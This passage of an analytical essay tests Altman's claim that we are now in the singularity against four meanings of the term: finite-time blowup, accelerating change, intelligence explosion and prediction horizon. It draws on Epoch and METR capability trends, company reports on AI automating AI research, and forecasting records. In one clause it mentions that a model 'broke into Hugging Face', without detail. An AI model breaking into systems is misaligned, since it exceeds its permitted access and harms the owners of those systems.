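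Marcus also skipped the reading that Altman emphasised in December, that growth is accelerating. When he considered growth that "accelerates beyond human control", he addressed only the part about control.

In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter wrote that the word "has a precise meaning", which they attributed to Vinge: machines exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves. This is too narrow as an account of how the word has been used, because Vinge's 1993 paper also counted enhanced human brains, which do not require a self-improving machine.

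Riemer and Peter also argued that today's systems meet neither condition. A language model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, stay fixed while people use it, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. That is correct, but Good's machine only has to design a better successor, which a model with fixed weights could do. Their observation that people still start and direct every round of improvement is more relevant. On the other condition, they argued that it makes no sense to ask whether AI is more intelligent than people, because humans and machines cannot be measured on the same scale. If so, nothing machines ever did could count as a singularity under their definition. This problem with the definition does not depend on what AI could do in 2026.

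### Whether progress is speeding up

If "singularity" means accelerating change, testing Altman's sentence requires a measurable quantity. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many AI tests into a Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Its later analysis, using data up to September 2026, puts the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its successor GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, which is about 16 points a year. On this index, progress sped up once, in 2024, and has been roughly steady since.

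METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, uses a different measure. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth, and later estimates, including one from Anthropic, put the doubling time at about four months. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, so its figures cannot show whether the pace changed again later in 2026.

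Whether a steady doubling counts as acceleration depends on the scale. Suppose a model's horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months. After one year it is 8 hours, and after two it is 64. The horizon grew by 7 hours in the first year and 56 in the second, but it doubled three times in each year. Progress therefore sped up if measured in hours and was steady if measured in doublings. Both descriptions fit the same record, and no further measurement would show that only one is right.

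Choosing between hours and doublings is a choice of definition, although people can have good reasons for it. An employer who pays by the hour will want to know how many hours of work a machine can do. A forecaster may prefer doublings because a straight line is easier to extend. Hours have a natural zero, and a difference of one hour means the same anywhere on the scale. Points on Epoch's index come from a statistical model, so someone could stretch the upper part of the scale and make the same results look like acceleration. The evidence for a change in 2024 is stronger because the change appears in both Epoch's points and METR's doublings.

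*The Gentle Singularity* describes technological progress as a smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This makes it harder to say why the singularity should be happening *now*. An exponential looks this way from every point, so someone on the same curve in 1926 could also have said that the singularity had begun. To justify choosing 2026, Altman would need a threshold, such as a doubling time too short for most people to adjust their plans before the next doubling.

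Accelerating change also requires technology to speed up its own development, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's measure shows what caused the faster progress. In 2024 OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length before answering, so one new method may explain much of the change. Companies have also spent far more. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest about 725 billion dollars in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before.

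Fast progress in AI also does not amount to the change in human life that Kurzweil's definition requires. World output is still growing at around 3 per cent a year, and investors do not seem to expect a break from that trend. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that expectations of explosive growth would raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, because people who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, applied a test of this kind after Huang's announcement and found markets nowhere near a singularity. This is evidence about what investors believe, and they could be wrong.

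### Machines that improve machines

Today's argument for an intelligence explosion applies Good's idea to AI research rather than to machine design in general. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a company can run very large numbers of them at once. These systems build better ones, which do better research, and so on.

The philosopher David Thorstad replied to arguments of this kind in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). His target is the claim that the general intelligence of machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the human level by orders of magnitude. He thinks that so strong a claim needs strong evidence, and gives reasons to expect growth to slow:

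- Good ideas become harder to find. Keeping up the usual doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.
- One slow step can hold up a whole process, however fast the other steps become.
- Hardware will run into physical limits.
- Exponentially more computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, for example in chess and weather forecasting.

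The figures on chips leave room for an explosion in growth, even though they show ideas getting much harder to find. An 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings, and over the same four decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with about five doublings of the transistor count. If chips did the research themselves, and a chip with twice as many transistors did twice as much of it, growth would speed up as long as each doubling of effort brought more than one doubling of the transistor count. The historical figure of about five is well above that threshold.

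The comparison with chess also depends on the choice of scale. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. A player whose rating rises steadily is therefore multiplying her odds, so whether her progress was "only steady" depends on whether one counts rating points or odds.

The point about slow steps is harder to answer. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had made an important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster. AI had improved AI, but the calculation was a small part of training, so training time fell by only 1 per cent.

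*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research group Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI develops better algorithms and training methods. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories. The software loop could be fast because it needs no new equipment, whereas a new chip design has to be manufactured and a new factory takes years to build. Delays in building factories would therefore slow the production loop but not necessarily the software loop, though software researchers still have to wait for experiments to run on the chips they have.

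Most of the evidence on the software loop comes from the companies themselves:

| Source | What the company reports | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (June 2026), *When AI builds itself* | Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code Anthropic adopted in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Writing code is only part of research |
| Anthropic (September 2026), a post on the pace of AI development | Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February | People supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings |
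| OpenAI (September 2026), *Research acceleration* | It has an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks of a few days | People set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human help |

These companies have reasons to impress investors, and outsiders cannot check most of the figures. The figures are also easy to misread. If writing code takes a third of a research team's time and AI makes it instant, the team works one and a half times as fast, not three times. In a small independent study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected the results in both cases.

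Even so, these percentages have grown strikingly fast, and a few more years like 2026 could change the answer. But the loop is still only partial, and far from a runaway one. Nobody has tested whether progress is self-sustaining as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the term, with no added people or computing power from outside. While investment rises by 77 per cent in a year, an observer cannot tell how much of the progress comes from the loop and how much from the money. A company could partly answer this by holding one team's staff and computing power fixed for a year, letting the team use each new model, and recording whether its rate of progress rose.

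People inside the industry also tend to place the decisive step in the future. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder (May 2026). Meta's head of AI, quoted by Common Dreams in November, said that forthcoming models could automate AI research.

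### Whether the future has become unpredictable

Vinge seemed to mean more than ordinary uncertainty when he spoke of an opaque wall across the future. The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the thirteen who commented on his concept in 1998, pointed out that a future is unpredictable only if people cannot rank the possible outcomes by probability. A doctor who cannot say whether a patient will recover can still advise him if she knows that eight in ten do. Past a true prediction horizon, she would have no reason to think recovery more likely than death.

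Altman still treated the future as predictable, even though his essay declared that we were past the event horizon. The essay forecast that 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out new insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that could do tasks in the real world. The first forecast has held up well. According to *Is This the Singularity?*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. Even if mathematicians find a mistake in the solution, Altman correctly predicted the kind of work AI would attempt.

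Other forecasters have done worse. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions, gave this a 2.3 per cent chance on average, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the standard in July 2025, so a forecast of 50 per cent would have been more accurate than either group's average.

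One question proves little, since unlikely things sometimes happen, but the institute saw the same tendency in 2026, when it reported that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. That is a poor record, but it does not mean the experts are past Nielsen's horizon, because a careful reader can allow for a mistake that forecasters keep repeating and predict better than they do. Some forecasts have also overestimated progress. LeCun could tease Musk about driverless cars in November because people had expected them to arrive years earlier.

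Forecasters also seem further apart than they are, because they define their terms differently. In July 2026, the typical estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. But their definition requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, so part of the eighteen-year gap probably comes from different definitions rather than different predictions.

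These records are evidence only about whether people have *already* lost the ability to foresee events, as Altman's sentence would imply. Vinge's claim was about the time after machines surpass human beings, so successful forecasts of earlier events cannot refute it. Forecasters could test his claim by writing down probabilities now for specific events after such a machine appears, such as whether national elections are still held ten years later. If those probabilities turn out no more accurate than giving every outcome equal odds, Vinge will have been right about the questions they chose.

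### The sentence under each sense

| Sense | Observation required | Evidence so far | Verdict on "we are now in the singularity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-time singularity | A quantity passes every limit | Every measured quantity is finite | False |
| Accelerating change | A named quantity keeps speeding up on a scale fixed in advance; for Kurzweil, human life is also transformed | Epoch's index has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, after slower progress before; METR's time horizon doubles about every four months; world output grows at about 3 per cent a year | True of AI if progress is counted in hours of work; on Epoch's index, true of 2024 but not clearly since; false of the world economy |
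| Intelligence explosion | Machines design their successors, and progress keeps accelerating without more people or more outside computing power | Anthropic rates Claude as leading 26 per cent of its AI research; at OpenAI people still set the priorities; nobody has separated the effect of the loop from that of investment | Not shown; a partial loop exists, and no runaway is visible |
| Prediction horizon | Forecasters do no better than equal odds across many questions | Experts have underestimated AI, but mostly in one direction; Altman's forecast for 2026 has done well | False of the present; untested for the time after machines surpass people |
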